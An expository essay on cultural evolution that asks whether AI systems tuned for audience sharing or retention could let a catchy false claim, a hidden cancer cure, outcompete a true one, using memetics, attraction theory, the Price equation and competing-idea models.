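# Selection for spread over truth among ideas shaped by AI

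## The question and the terms it needs

How widely an idea spreads depends on how readily people pass it on and how long they keep it, and truth is only one of the things that can help with either. Anthropologists, psychologists, biologists and economists have studied for decades why some ideas become common and others die out, often under the name of cultural evolution. AI systems now write, choose and pass on ideas alongside people, and the companies and campaigns that run them can adjust the systems based on how audiences respond.

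One false but catchy claim about cancer is that pharmaceutical companies already have a cure and suppress it to protect their profits. A true but rather dull claim is that cancer is a large group of distinct diseases, which start in different kinds of cell and need different treatments, so a single cure is very unlikely to exist. Even the number of diseases needs a qualification, since Worldwide Cancer Research's *Could somebody be hiding the cure for cancer?* (2020) gives it as over 200 and the National Cancer Institute's *What Is Cancer?* as more than 100 types. According to *Busting the conspiracy*, a page from the British childhood cancer charity CCLG, rumours of a hidden cure go back more than a hundred years and persist because people like to talk about dramatic things. That explanation is plausible, but the charity offers no data for it.

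Suppose a campaign uses an AI system to write about cancer and adjusts the system each week towards whatever its readers share and go on believing. Would the claim that a cure is being hidden outcompete the true one? The hidden-cure claim gives its holder a reply to almost any objection, since an oncologist who denies it may be in on the secret, and a cover-up would explain the missing evidence. That makes it a candidate for a resistant belief, meaning one that lowers its holder's chance of being persuaded out of it. A separate question is whether a resistant belief could last permanently, in one person or in a whole population.

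The two cancer claims are variants, meaning competing versions of an idea that a person could hold. Both answer the question of why medicine has not cured cancer, and a person who accepts one has little reason to accept the other. A carrier is a person or AI system that holds an idea and can pass it on. An AI system "holds" an idea only in the sense that some prompt will make it produce the idea, whether or not the system believes anything.

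Transmissibility is how readily a variant passes from one holder to another. Suppose a hundred people who hold the hidden-cure claim each tell a friend, and thirty of the friends adopt it. If a hundred people who know about the many diseases each tell a friend and only five adopt that view, the hidden-cure claim is more transmissible. Retention is how long a holder keeps a variant before dropping or replacing it.

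There is some direct evidence on whether people retain the hidden-cure claim. Williams, Ling and colleagues (2024), in *People do change their beliefs about conspiracy theories*, asked 498 Australians and New Zealanders about ten conspiracy theories every month from March to September 2021. The suppressed cancer cure was the most popular of the ten, with 17.9% agreeing at the start and 20.2% at the end. The small rise need not mean that the claim was spreading, because only 331 people answered the last survey and those with stronger conspiracy beliefs were somewhat more likely to keep coming back. For each theory, roughly as many people took up the belief as gave it up, and most did neither. Differences between people accounted for about 91% of the variation in overall scores, which leaves little for changes of mind. Six months is short, however, and all ten theories were already circulating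 when the study began, so the result concerns how people keep familiar claims and may not hold for new ones.

### Sharing, believing and acting

Sharing a claim, believing it, and acting on it are easily confused. In practice, people can do one without the others, so measuring one is a poor substitute for measuring the others.

Eric Oliver and Thomas Wood, political scientists at the University of Chicago, surveyed 1,351 American adults about a claim similar to the hidden-cure claim, that the Food and Drug Administration keeps natural cures from the public under pressure from drug companies. The Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society reported that 63% had heard the claim before. Only 37% agreed with it, according to Live Science's *Nearly 50% in US Believe in Medical Conspiracy Theories*, so it had reached many more people than it had convinced. People also repeat claims they reject, as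 jokes, to ask whether they are true, or to argue against them. The charity page from CCLG, for example, restates the hidden-cure claim to every reader in order to refute it.

Agreement in a survey is also an imperfect measure of belief. Williams and colleagues caution that they recorded what people said they agreed with and could not tell how deeply they believed it. The gap between their figure of about 20% and the American 37% may be due as much to differences in wording and samples as to differences in conviction.

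Acting on a belief is a further step, and false beliefs about cancer do most of their damage when people act on them. *Survey shows 4 in 10 Americans believe alternative therapies can cure cancer* (The Cancer Letter, 2018) also cites research showing that patients who use alternative therapies instead of standard treatment die at much higher rates. Presumably, most of the Americans who hold this belief will never have to choose between the two.

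Varet, Fournier and Delouvée (2024), in *Assessing the role of conspiracy beliefs in oncological treatment decisions*, tested whether changing people's beliefs would change their treatment intentions. They randomly gave 242 French-speaking adults one of two invented newspaper articles. In one, the writer claimed that chemotherapy does not work as advertised and that the industry falsifies the evidence; in the other, the writer argued that chemotherapy works and that there is no conspiracy. Everyone then imagined having a cancer for which a doctor recommended chemotherapy. Those who had read the conspiracy article reported more belief in conspiracies about chemotherapy, less intention to accept it, and more intention to use unconventional medicine. A further experiment with a fuller design gave the same pattern. The illness was imagined, though, and a real diagnosis could change people's intentions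 in either direction.

Conspiracy beliefs do not always lead to the behavior one would expect. *Health conspiracy theories*, a scoping review, covers work linking such theories to heavier reliance on complementary and alternative medicine, but also studies in which AIDS-related conspiracy beliefs were associated with more HIV testing and did not keep people from taking part in biomedical research.

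A simple model helps explain why people can hold a claim that they would not act on. McAdams (2026), in *The Economic Epidemiology of Ideas*, models a person who meets an idea, judges the probability p that it is true, and keeps it only if the expected payoff is positive. A true idea brings a gain π_T and a false one a loss π_F, a negative number. The expected payoff is pπ_T + (1 − p)π_F, which is positive only when p is greater than −π_F / (π_T − π_F). Suppose a true idea brings a gain of 1. If a false one brings a loss of 3, the person should keep the idea only when it seems more than 75% likely to be true. If the loss is 0.1, any probability above about 9% is enough.

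In this model the payoffs can stand for the results of an action that the idea makes possible, such as buying a product or following a recipe. The model gives everyone the same payoffs, but a reader can let them differ. A healthy person with no treatment to choose loses almost nothing by keeping the hidden-cure claim even if it is unlikely to be true, but a patient deciding whether to refuse chemotherapy could lose a great deal and should demand far better evidence. In practice, people with more at stake may well demand less evidence. CCLG describes the claim as most dangerous when it reaches parents who have just heard that no further treatment exists for their child, and these parents most want it to be true.

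### Accurate claims and true conclusions

A message usually contains several factual claims and a conclusion the writer wants the reader to accept. The claims can be accurate while the conclusion is false, or the other way round. Checking a message sentence by sentence measures the accuracy of its claims, but may show little about whether readers end up believing something true.

A writer might want people to reject the hidden-cure claim, which is false. Telling them that doctors can now cure nine cancers in ten would support a true conclusion with an invented number. That number may work better than the real figure from Worldwide Cancer Research, that half of the people diagnosed in Britain in 2019 would survive for ten years or more.

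Sincere arguments also sometimes have weak premises. Both charities rely on a model by the researcher David Robert Grimes that estimates how long a conspiracy can stay secret, based on how many people are in on it. With some 700,000 people involved, a figure based on drug company staff, a hidden cure would come out in a little over three years. A real cover-up might not need to include all of them, and under the same model a secret among fewer than 1,250 people could last ten years. The calculation is therefore less decisive than it looks, but the conclusion does not depend on it. Cancers differ greatly from one another, which is a stronger reason to doubt that there is a single hidden cure.

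The opposite case is a set of accurate facts that invites a false conclusion. Varet and colleagues came close to testing one. In an earlier experiment, they used genuine press reports to write an article about the Mediator affair, a French drug scandal, stressing how those involved had put money ahead of public health. Readers were no more inclined to believe in conspiracies about chemotherapy than people who had read nothing. But the article never argued for such conspiracies, and it might have been more persuasive if it had.

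All of this assumes that there is a fact of the matter. A factual belief is true when the world is as the belief describes it, regardless of who holds it or how many people do. Nobody can search every laboratory for the hidden cure, so calling that belief "false" means that the evidence against it is overwhelming. Some philosophers think that a value judgement such as "a patient should have the last word on treatment" can be true in much the same way as a claim about cells, while others think that it expresses an attitude and is neither true nor false. The two questions about AI and resistant beliefs concern factual beliefs, so they don't depend on resolving that dispute.

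### Ideas as a population

The biologist Richard Dawkins popularised treating ideas as a population in which some kinds multiply and others disappear. In *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins (1976) proposed that tunes, catchphrases, fashions and beliefs pass from brain to brain by imitation, much as genes pass from body to body. He called the unit that gets passed on a "meme", shortened from "mimeme", which he took from a Greek root, so that it would sound like "gene". Memes compete, on his account, because a brain can attend to only one or a few things at once, and airtime and shelf space are limited. He warned that words like "selfish" were a figure of speech, meaning only that the ideas with features that help them spread are the ones we later find everywhere.

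Dawkins's best small example is the song "Auld Lang Syne". Burns wrote "For auld lang syne", but most people now sing "For the sake of auld lang syne". In a note to the 1989 edition, Dawkins attributes the change to the hiss of the s and the hard k in "sake", which stand out when a crowd sings, so a child learning the words hears the wrong version more easily. The error spreads without anyone having to prefer it, and for a reason unrelated to correctness. The hidden-cure claim raises the same worry about beliefs.

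The word "meme" has taken on a larger role than Dawkins intended. He recalled in Time's *The Selfish Meme* (1999) that he first wanted only to show that natural selection could work on things other than genes. He had acknowledged from the start that people alter ideas as they pass them on, and researchers still dispute whether ideas are copied at all.

### Language models and how audiences can shape them

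A language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes the probability of each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. To write, the program picks a likely continuation, adds it to the text, and repeats. Engineers produce such a model by running it on a very large amount of mostly human writing and adjusting its internal numbers, often billions of them, until its predictions improve. Both cancer claims appear many times in that writing, so the model can produce either one in hundreds of different wordings.

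Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, in *Machine Culture*, describe how AI affects culture using three properties of any evolving system. Variation means that different versions exist, transmission means that versions pass from one holder to another, and selection means that some versions become more common because more people adopt them. Language models add variation by writing new versions, and they transmit what they have learned. Selection comes in when somebody records how people respond and uses the record to decide what the model writes next.

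That can happen without any change to the model's internal numbers. A campaign might ask a model for fifty short posts on why there is no cure for cancer, show each to a thousand readers, and keep the five that readers share most. It might then paste those five into its instructions to the model and ask for fifty more like them. After several rounds, the posts can differ a good deal from anything the model wrote at first.

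Engineers can also change the model itself. In reinforcement learning, they score each output and adjust the model's internal numbers so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The scores often come from people who compare two answers and choose the better one, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers use it to make models more helpful and less likely to produce harmful text, and it need not involve persuasion. Persuasion tuning means training or prompting a model, or selecting its outputs, according to how much the outputs persuade an audience.

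Much then depends on what the score measures. A campaign that counts shares on the day of posting is tuning for transmissibility. One that asks its readers a month later whether they still agree is tuning for retention, which is slower and more expensive to measure. Neither score measures accuracy, which counts only as far as readers reward it or where someone adds a separate test. Brinkmann and colleagues list the spread of "highly believable myths" as a possible unintended result of adapting machines to human feedback. They present this as a tentative conjecture, and persuasion experiments are one way to test it.

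No one in this process has to want people to believe falsehoods. In McAdams's model, producers of ideas earn the same fixed sum each time someone keeps one of their ideas, whether it is true or false. A company that earns money when users return to its chatbot is in a similar position. Even without deliberate tuning, users choose among the available systems, and those whose answers they like stay in use.

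## Two ways an idea becomes common: copying and reconstruction

Many ideas become common because people choose which existing versions to copy, as when a campaign keeps only the posts its readers share most. An idea can also become common because people change it as they pass it on, and most of them change it in the same direction. The difference matters for a true idea that spreads badly, such as the duller claim about cancer. If people only choose and copy, that claim will eventually disappear. If they also work things out for themselves, some will arrive at it again even when few people around them believe it.

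### Memes and the problem of fidelity

Memetics, the line of research that followed from Dawkins's proposal, treats ideas as replicators, things that can produce copies of themselves, as genes do. Dawkins named three qualities that help a replicator succeed: longevity, fecundity (the number of copies it produces) and copying-fidelity. He thought the longevity of any single copy mattered little, since a tune in one person's head lasts only as long as that person does. The psychologist Susan Blackmore takes the analogy further. She argues in *Gene and Meme* that our ancestors became able to imitate so accurately that a second replicator appeared beside the gene, and that memes now use people and their technology to multiply. She means this figuratively, as Dawkins did.

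Dawkins admitted that he was "on shaky ground" about how faithfully ideas are copied. Scientists rarely repeat a colleague's idea unchanged, and he had reworked the ideas of the biologist Robert Trivers for his own book. He therefore defined the meme as whatever all the versions of an idea share. Biologists who accept Darwin's theory learned it from different authors and would put it differently, but they share a core idea, which he counted as the meme. This makes the meme stable by definition, but it doesn't explain why the core survives rewording.

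Selection depends on accurate copying. A version that spreads slightly better than its rivals becomes more common only if the people who pick it up pass on the same version. If most of them garble it, it loses that advantage within a few retellings.

The anthropologist Dan Sperber argues that ideas change too much in retelling to be replicators, and he proposes cultural attraction theory instead. Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015), in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, explain it with Cinderella. Hardly anyone repeats the story word for word, yet the pumpkin coach and the wicked stepmother are still in it. On Sperber's account, tellers rebuild the story each time, and they tend to include those details because they are memorable. Retellings therefore tend to move towards a familiar form, called a cultural attractor, whatever version they started from.

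Sperber's *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000) adds that two versions can be causally linked and closely resemble each other without one being a copy of the other. In contagious laughter, one person's laugh sets off another's and the two sound alike, but the second person already knew how to laugh and only needed a trigger.

Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, point out that when a lecturer misspells a word, a student taking notes usually writes it correctly. If students only copied, the mistake would pass into their notes and on to anyone who learned from them. Crowds still sing "for the sake of auld lang syne", a mistake that survived because few of them knew what Burns had written. Students can correct the spelling only because they already know it, and most would probably copy down a wrong date for an obscure battle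 without noticing.

### Choosing a version and changing it

In the 1980s, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson developed a third account, using mathematical tools from population genetics without assuming that ideas behave like genes. In most of their models, people copy fairly accurately but are selective about what or whom they copy. They may follow the majority or learn from someone with high status. They may also show content bias, a tendency to adopt, remember or pass on a variant because of what it says, regardless of who says it.

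Boyd and Richerson also modelled guided variation, in which a person picks up a variant from anybody, changes it through trial and error or reasoning, and passes on the new version. For example, someone might hear only the hidden-cure claim, learn from a nurse that leukaemia and bowel cancer need quite different treatment, and then tell friends that there are many cancers. Someone who hears both cancer claims and adopts the hidden-cure claim because it is more gripping shows content bias instead.

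Acerbi and Mesoudi point out that the strength of content bias depends on how much variety the population contains, whereas guided variation works regardless. If everyone within reach believes in the hidden cure, a preference for accuracy cannot help, because nobody is offering the accurate claim, but a person who investigates can still find it. Any argument that a false belief could become permanent therefore has to account for guided variation as well as competition between existing claims.

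Researchers disagree over a model of which process wins when copying and reconstruction pull in opposite directions. In the model, Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd imagined views of the moon ranging from a being with intentions to a big rock. Mixed views are less coherent, so people drift towards one end or the other. Henrich and Boyd showed that if people near the rock end attract slightly more learners, everyone eventually reaches the rock view, however strong the pull of the other end, as long as at least one person starts close enough to the rock view. This is because once people have settled at the two ends, the ends behave like two faithfully copied variants, and the one with more learners takes over.

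Nicolas Claidière and Sperber replied that this result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the view with more learners lies exactly at one end. If people most admire a mixed view, the population will still drift to one end, but where the admired view lies determines which. The second is that nobody who reaches an end ever leaves it. If people sometimes cross over, the outcome depends on the strength of both forces. Acerbi and Mesoudi find this reply more convincing but doubt that models alone can settle the matter. The reply seems clearly right for true and false beliefs, since people change their minds in both directions.

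Acerbi and Mesoudi see accurate copying and complete reconstruction as the ends of a continuum. Parents nearly always give a baby an existing name and leave it unchanged, so names are close to the copying end, while oral storytelling is nearer the other. The claim in *The Trouble with Memes* that accurate transmission is the exception in culture is too strong for many skills. Leaving out one of the ten steps of a Windsor knot spoils the knot, so a learner has to copy the whole sequence.

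Where an idea falls on the continuum also depends on how much detail one uses to describe it. The plot of Cinderella passes on almost intact, while its sentences change with each telling. Similarly, people who repeat the hidden-cure claim may disagree about what the cure is and which company has it, but still agree that somebody is hiding it.

How faithfully a post is copied also depends on the medium. Pressing a share button reproduces a post exactly. Some Facebook posts instead ask readers to copy and paste the text by hand, and in a study that Acerbi and Mesoudi cite, about 11% of such copies contained changes. Some of the changes shifted the message in a particular direction. Among conservatives, a sentence saying that no one should die because they can't afford health insurance became one saying that no one should die because the government is involved in health care.

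Attraction theorists deny that their view is just guided variation under another name. Scott-Phillips, Blancke and Heintz, in *Four misunderstandings about cultural attraction*, object that Boyd and Richerson's approach treats people's alterations as departures from faithful copying, and so mainly as a source of change. In attraction theory, the alterations also keep a version stable. *Culture without copying or selection* adds that guided variation describes learning that leads people towards something better, while retellings can converge on a version without improving it. This second distinction matters more for questions about truth, because people who alter a claim by checking it may converge on the truth, while people who alter it merely by retelling it may converge on something false.

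Much of the remaining disagreement is about terminology. According to *What are cultural attractors?*, most researchers now agree that people both preserve and transform ideas. They still disagree about how much each process contributes in particular cases.

### A table that covers both processes

Claidière and colleagues represent both processes in one simple table. Their example is the word "data", which some English speakers pronounce "dar-ta" and others "day-ta". Each row shows how many new uses of each pronunciation result, on average, from one existing use.

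| | New uses of "dar-ta" | New uses of "day-ta" |
|---|---|---|
| Each use of "dar-ta" | 5 | 4 |
| Each use of "day-ta" | 0.1 | 5 |

The numbers are invented, but the idea behind them is that "day-ta" fits English sound patterns better. Someone who hears "dar-ta" will often say "day-ta", and the reverse is rare. To find the share of "day-ta" at the next step, multiply each pronunciation's current share by its entry in the "day-ta" column, add the results, and divide by the total number of new uses. In symbols, with F_X for the share of type X and I_XY for the number of new uses of type Y that each use of X produces:

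F_Y(next) = Σ_X F_X · I_XY / Σ_X (F_X · Σ_Z I_XZ)

Suppose 99.9% of speakers say "dar-ta" at first. The new uses of "day-ta" come to 0.999 × 4 + 0.001 × 5, or about 4.0 out of roughly 9.0 in all, so its share jumps to 44% after one step. After forty steps it has settled at 86%. Each pronunciation gives rise to 5 new uses of itself, so neither reproduces itself better than the other. "Dar-ta" gives rise to more new uses in total, 9 against 5.1, but it becomes less common because 4 of those 9 are uses of "day-ta".

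Selection corresponds to a table in which almost everything lies on the diagonal. If each A produces 4 new As, each B produces 5 new Bs, and conversions are very rare, B takes over and A survives only at a low frequency. Claidière and colleagues conclude that selection is a special case of attraction. Acerbi and Mesoudi object that "attraction" then covers every directional change, and prefer to keep the word for transformation. The table can be used with either definition. The table's inventors describe it as a sketch to aid intuition, and they give no method for estimating the entries from real data.

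### What the Price equation separates

The Price equation, which the geneticist George Price published in 1970, splits any change in a population's average into one part due to selection and another due to transformation. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, applies it to singers who learn songs from an older generation. Each singer has a trait, z, which in his example is how unpredictable their songs are. Each older singer also has a cultural fitness, w, which is the number of younger singers they influence. With a bar for an average and Δ for a change, the equation is:

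w̄ Δz̄ = cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

The left side is the change in the average song from one generation to the next, multiplied by average fitness. The first term on the right, the covariance, measures selection. It is positive if singers with less predictable songs have more learners, negative if they have fewer, and zero if predictability and number of learners are unrelated. The second term measures transformation. For each teacher and learner, Δz is how far the learner's songs differ from what they heard. The term averages these differences, giving more weight to teachers with more learners.

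Random mistakes don't, on average, add to the transformation term. Nettle's *What is cultural evolution like?* uses noses as an example. If children's noses were as likely to be shorter than their parents' as longer, the differences would cancel out. If children's noses were always a little longer, noses would grow over the generations even without selection, and could grow even if long-nosed people had somewhat fewer children. With genes, the transformation term is usually close to zero because the machinery that copies DNA treats every sequence alike, which people don't do with ideas.

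Nettle simulated a thousand singers over twenty generations, with each new singer learning from five older ones. In one run, singers with simpler songs attracted more learners, who copied them without bias. In another, learners chose teachers at random but forgot some of the surprising notes and filled the gaps with obvious ones. In the third, virtuosos with complicated songs attracted the most learners, but the learners simplified the songs enough to outweigh the virtuosos' influence. Songs became simpler at almost the same pace in all three runs. An observer who saw only the trend could not tell whether selection had produced it or worked against it. Someone watching the hidden-cure claim become more common would have the same problem.

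Experiments can separate the two processes. In a transmission chain, each participant retells or reproduces what the previous one produced. Everyone has exactly one successor, so the selection term is zero and any systematic change must come from transformation. Acerbi and Mesoudi describe a chain study in which the first participant learned random pairings of made-up words with shades of colour, and each later participant learned from the one before. Over thirteen steps, the pairings drifted towards the colour groupings of real languages. Acerbi and Mesoudi knew of only one study that had compared transformation with selection directly, using stories with varying amounts of disgusting content. Both processes favoured disgust, and selection seemed to have the larger effect.

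These chains show that transformation alone can produce cultural patterns, but not how many of those patterns arose that way, because the design excludes selection.

*Price's equation made clear* explains that the equation follows from definitions, so it divides up a change rather than predicting it. Applying it requires knowing who influenced whom, but Nettle points out that in ordinary discussion two people may change each other's minds several times, and then neither is simply the teacher.

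### An illustration with the two cancer claims

This example uses made-up numbers to show how the two processes interact. Suppose everyone holds one of the two cancer claims. T is the share who hold the true claim and F is the share who hold the false one, so T + F = 1. Each round has two steps.

Selection acts first. The hidden-cure claim spreads slightly better than the true claim, so its odds (the number of holders of the false claim for each holder of the true one) rise by a factor of 1.05. Then, through transformation, 2% of holders of the false claim switch to the true one (the correction rate) after checking their claim, rediscovering the truth or meeting new evidence. Another 1% of holders of the true claim switch to the false one, perhaps because they misremember or oversimplify.

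Starting from an even split, selection raises the odds of holding the false claim rather than the true one from 1 to 1.05, which lowers the true share from 50% to 48.8%. Correction then adds back 2% of the 51.2% who hold the false claim, or about 1.0 percentage point, and slips remove about 0.5, so the true share ends the round at 49.3%. In the Price equation, with z equal to 1 for holders of the true claim and 0 for holders of the false one, selection contributes −1.2 points and transformation +0.5.

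Without the selection step, the shares stop changing when the number of people corrected equals the number who slip. That happens when 0.02F = 0.01T, so the true claim ends up with about 67% of the holders, twice the false claim's share.

With selection, the share after a full round is:

T(next) = (0.99T + 0.02 × 1.05F) / (T + 1.05F)

The true share settles where T(next) equals T. Replacing F with 1 − T gives 0.05T² − 0.081T + 0.021 = 0, whose only solution between 0 and 1 is about 0.32. An advantage of 5% per round is enough to turn a two-thirds majority for the truth into a one-third minority. If the correction rate rises to 8%, the equation becomes 0.05T² − 0.144T + 0.084 = 0, and the true share settles at about 81%. A correction rate of about 3.3% would give an even split. The population reaches these shares whatever mix it starts with.

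| Correction rate | Slip rate | Factor on the odds of the false claim | Long-run true share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | none | 67% |
| 2% | 1% | 1.05 | 32% |
| 8% | 1% | 1.05 | 81% |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 1.05 | 4% |
| 1% | 2% | 1.05 | 14% |

With selection alone, and no corrections or slips, the odds in favor of the false claim would grow from even to about 131 to 1 within a hundred rounds, and they would keep growing. Correction limits this growth because the more common the false claim becomes, the more people there are to correct. Eventually the true claim gains as many people from correction as it loses to selection, and the shares stay the same while individuals keep switching between the two claims. The balance that Williams and colleagues found between people taking up and giving up conspiracy theories may be of this kind, though a survey can't show which forces produced it.

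The fourth row of the table keeps the two-to-one ratio of correction to error used in the first two, but makes both ten times rarer, and the true share falls to 4%. This is roughly what might happen if people stopped retelling or checking claims and only pressed the share button. Accurate copying prevents both the distortion of true claims and the correction of false ones, so selection has more influence on the outcome.

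The arithmetic is an instance of a standard model. *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals* gives the general version, in which each variant has its own fitness and its own chance of turning into each of the others during learning. The illustration simplifies real life in at least one important way by keeping its rates constant. People may become less likely to check a claim once everybody they know believes it, which would lower the correction rate when correction is most needed.

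### Where the attractors lie

Truth can survive even if it spreads less easily, as long as retelling and checking lead people back to it often enough. John Stuart Mill's confidence that suppressed truths get rediscovered relies on the same mechanism. This helps truth only if the attractors are true. In the last row of the table, people drift away from the true claim, and it ends with 14% of the population. Even with no disadvantage in spread, it would have only a third.

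Some attractors are false beliefs. Scott-Phillips and colleagues give the example of the belief that genetically modified food is a health risk, which they describe as widespread and stable despite a lack of scientific evidence. One proposed explanation is that people intuitively think of living things as having a fixed essence, so inserting a foreign gene seems like contamination. People with this intuition could arrive at the belief without hearing a good argument for it, and could rebuild it after forgetting the details. Scott-Phillips and colleagues acknowledge that this explanation came after the fact. They also stress that calling a belief an attractor only describes where versions cluster and does not explain why.

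Either cancer claim could become the more common one. A patient whose treatment differs from a neighbour's has some evidence that cancers are not all alike, and doctors see such evidence every day. But the single word "cancer" makes it natural to think of a single disease with a single cure, and a listener who forgets the explanation about different kinds of cell may remember only that idea. Nobody seems to have run a transmission chain experiment on these two claims, so this is a guess. It suggests that any serious model should have separate rates for retelling from memory and checking against the world, because the two may favour different claims.

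According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, attractors emerge, change and disappear over time, partly because of things outside people's heads, such as the available measuring tools. Reliable public statistics on cancer may make the true claim easier to arrive at. So might a language model that answers questions about cancer accurately, although chains of such models may have attractors of their own.

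## Spread and retention as separate strengths of an idea

In the example of the two cancer claims, a single factor of 1.05 represented every advantage the hidden-cure claim had over its rival. A claim can have an advantage because people take it up more readily or because they keep it longer, and an idea may be strong in one respect and weak in the other. A rumour can reach a whole town in a week and disappear within a month, while the few people who hear a dull fact may remember it for life.

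### Learning more than once

An organism receives its genes once and keeps them until it dies, but people can drop an idea and pick it up again. *Repeated learning makes cultural evolution unique* (Strimling, Enquist and Eriksson, 2009) models this difference. Each variant in the model has one number for how readily it spreads and another for how well people retain it. One example compares a variant with 0.8 for spread and 0.2 for retention with a variant that has 0.2 for spread and 0.9 for retention.

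A simplified calculation with these numbers shows why repetition matters. Suppose someone starts with neither variant and has a series of encounters, half with holders of the catchy variant and half with holders of the sticky one. The spread number is the chance that a person with neither variant takes up the one they meet. The retention number is the chance that a person with a variant still has it after an encounter.

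| Encounters so far | Chance of holding the catchy variant | Chance of holding the sticky variant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% |
| 3 | 29% | 18% |
| 5 | 26% | 25% |
| 6 | 25% | 27% |
| Very many | 20% | 40% |

The catchy variant leads until the sixth encounter. In the long run, each variant's share is proportional to its spread number multiplied by the average time people keep it. With a retention chance of r, that time is 1/(1 − r) encounters, or 1.25 for the catchy variant and 10 for the sticky one. The products are 0.8 × 1.25 = 1 and 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the sticky variant gets twice the share.

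The product of spread and retention works here as a success index, a single number for each variant that predicts which will win. Strimling and colleagues found that such an index exists when people have many chances to learn, whether from parents, other older people or peers, but may be logically impossible when chances are few. An index puts all variants in one fixed order, which is impossible if, for example, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

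This is their objection to equating cultural with biological fitness. It doesn't apply to the Price equation, which only uses counts of learners made after the event, but it does mean we can't assume that every idea has a built-in fitness that determines its future. In a press release on idw, a German science news service, Enquist said that a theory less tied to biological thinking had a better chance of success. Most people probably hear common health claims often enough to count as having many chances, but someone who hears an obscure claim only once or twice does not.

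### Two ideas competing for the same people

Epidemiologists have equations for diseases that people can catch more than once, and the same equations can describe two ideas competing for holders. Suppose that each person holds a true idea, a false idea or neither. Let p_T and p_F be the shares who hold the true and the false idea, and s the share who hold neither:

dp_T/dt = b_T·p_T·s − d_T·p_T

dp_F/dt = b_F·p_F·s − d_F·p_F

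s = 1 − p_T − p_F

The left side of each equation is how fast the idea's share is changing. The number b is the idea's transmissibility, the number of people each holder would win over per week if nobody else held either idea. The number d is the chance per week that a holder drops the idea, so people keep it for 1/d weeks on average. This makes b/d the average number of people one holder would win over before dropping the idea, if nearly everyone were still open to it.

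An idea with no rival grows as long as b·s is greater than d. As it grows, fewer people are left to win over, so s falls, and growth stops when s reaches d/b. If b/d is below 1, the idea never spreads. Enquist, Strimling and colleagues found a similar threshold for traditions in *One cultural parent makes no culture* (2010). A tradition lasts only if copying accuracy multiplied by the number of people each learner learns from is greater than 1. With a single teacher and 90% accuracy, about 35% of learners would still have the tradition after ten generations.

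When two ideas compete, the one with the larger b/d excludes the other. To see why, divide each equation by its own p, which gives the growth rate per holder, b·s − d. Dividing again by b gives s − d/b. Subtracting the false idea's version from the true idea's makes s cancel. Because the growth rate per holder is also the rate of change of ln p, the natural logarithm of the share, the result is:

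(1/b_T)·d(ln p_T)/dt − (1/b_F)·d(ln p_F)/dt = d_F/b_F − d_T/b_T

The right side is constant. If the true idea has the larger b/d, the right side is positive, so (ln p_T)/b_T − (ln p_F)/b_F grows without limit. A share cannot exceed 1, so ln p_T cannot rise above zero. Therefore ln p_F must fall without limit, and the false idea's share approaches zero. The starting shares affect how long this takes but not which idea wins.

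Suppose, with invented numbers, that the true idea has a weekly spread rate b = 0.3 and a weekly loss rate d = 0.05, a ratio of 6, while the false idea has b = 0.6 and d = 0.2, a ratio of 3. The false idea spreads twice as fast, but people keep it for 5 weeks on average instead of 20. If each idea starts with 1% of the population, the false one reaches 26% by week 10 and the true one 8%. The false idea peaks at 48% around week 19. The true idea overtakes it around week 36 and ends up with 83% of the population, while the false idea falls back below 1% by week 88. An observer who stopped watching in week 20 would wrongly expect the false idea to stay ahead.

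### Tuning for sharing and tuning for staying

Suppose a campaign uses an AI system to reword the false idea, either for sharing, which raises b by half, or for retention, which cuts d from 0.2 to 0.08.

| Idea | b | d | b/d | Early growth per week (b − d) | Outcome against the true idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.3 | 0.05 | 6 | 0.25 | |
| False, untuned | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.40 | Disappears |
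| False, tuned for sharing | 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 0.70 | Disappears |
| False, tuned for retention | 0.6 | 0.08 | 7.5 | 0.52 | Wins |

The version tuned for sharing grows fastest at first, but the version tuned for retention overtakes it and would eventually hold 87% of the population.

In the model, dividing d by 2.5 and multiplying b by 2.5 both give a ratio of 7.5, so retention is not more valuable in itself. But b and d differ in how far they can move and how easily a campaign can see the effect. People have limited time for conversation and reading, which limits b, while b/d has no similar limit as d approaches zero. With d at 0.01, the false idea's ratio would be 60, and some beliefs may lower their own d by making holders harder to persuade. A campaign that counts only early shares would also choose the wrong version, because the benefit of a lower d appears weeks later.

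An advantage in retention takes effect slowly. If the true idea is already established and the retention-tuned one starts at 1%, the newcomer initially grows by only about 2% a week and takes nearly five years to catch up. Over that time, people might have many occasions to check the claim. If checking moved just over 2% of the false idea's holders to the true one each week, the false idea would lose holders at a rate above 0.10, its ratio would fall below 6, and the true idea would win.

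Nobody has measured b and d for the two cancer claims. Surveys that question the same people more than once, like the one by Williams and colleagues, can show how often people drop a belief, but estimating b also requires knowing who passed the belief to whom.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, an idea can spread only to people who hold neither idea. In real life, believers in a hidden cure also argue with people who hold the true idea, and sometimes one side converts the other. Suppose these arguments favour the false idea, so that each of its holders converts a net c·p_T holders of the true idea a week.

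With the original numbers, the true idea settles with 5/6 of the population, and 1/6 hold neither. Each holder of the false idea then wins over 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.10 uncommitted people and c × 5/6 converts a week, against a drop rate of 0.20, so the false idea can spread if c is above 0.12. A similar calculation shows that the true idea can spread in a population where the false one is established only if c is below 0.075. Between those values, whichever idea is common first stays common. Above 0.12, the false idea's advantage in argument lets it win despite its lower b/d.

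In the extreme case, every new idea displaces an old one. *Competition-induced criticality in a model of meme popularity* (2013) describes a model in which each screen shows one meme until another overwrites it. Two memes that start on a few screens grow exponentially while most screens are empty. Once the screens are full, each meme gains, on average, as many screens as it loses to overwriting. The memes do not differ in quality, so chance decides which becomes popular.

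In the equations, everyone also meets everyone else equally often. *Dynamics of competing ideas in complex social systems* (2011) places two mutually exclusive ideas on a scale-free network, in which most people have few contacts and a few have very many. The two cannot stably coexist there either. If their spreading rates differ widely, the stronger idea wins from any starting point. If the rates are close, such as 0.3 and 0.25, either can drive out the other, depending on how many people hold each at the start. A head start therefore matters more on such a network than in the simple model, where the slightly stronger idea always wins in the end.

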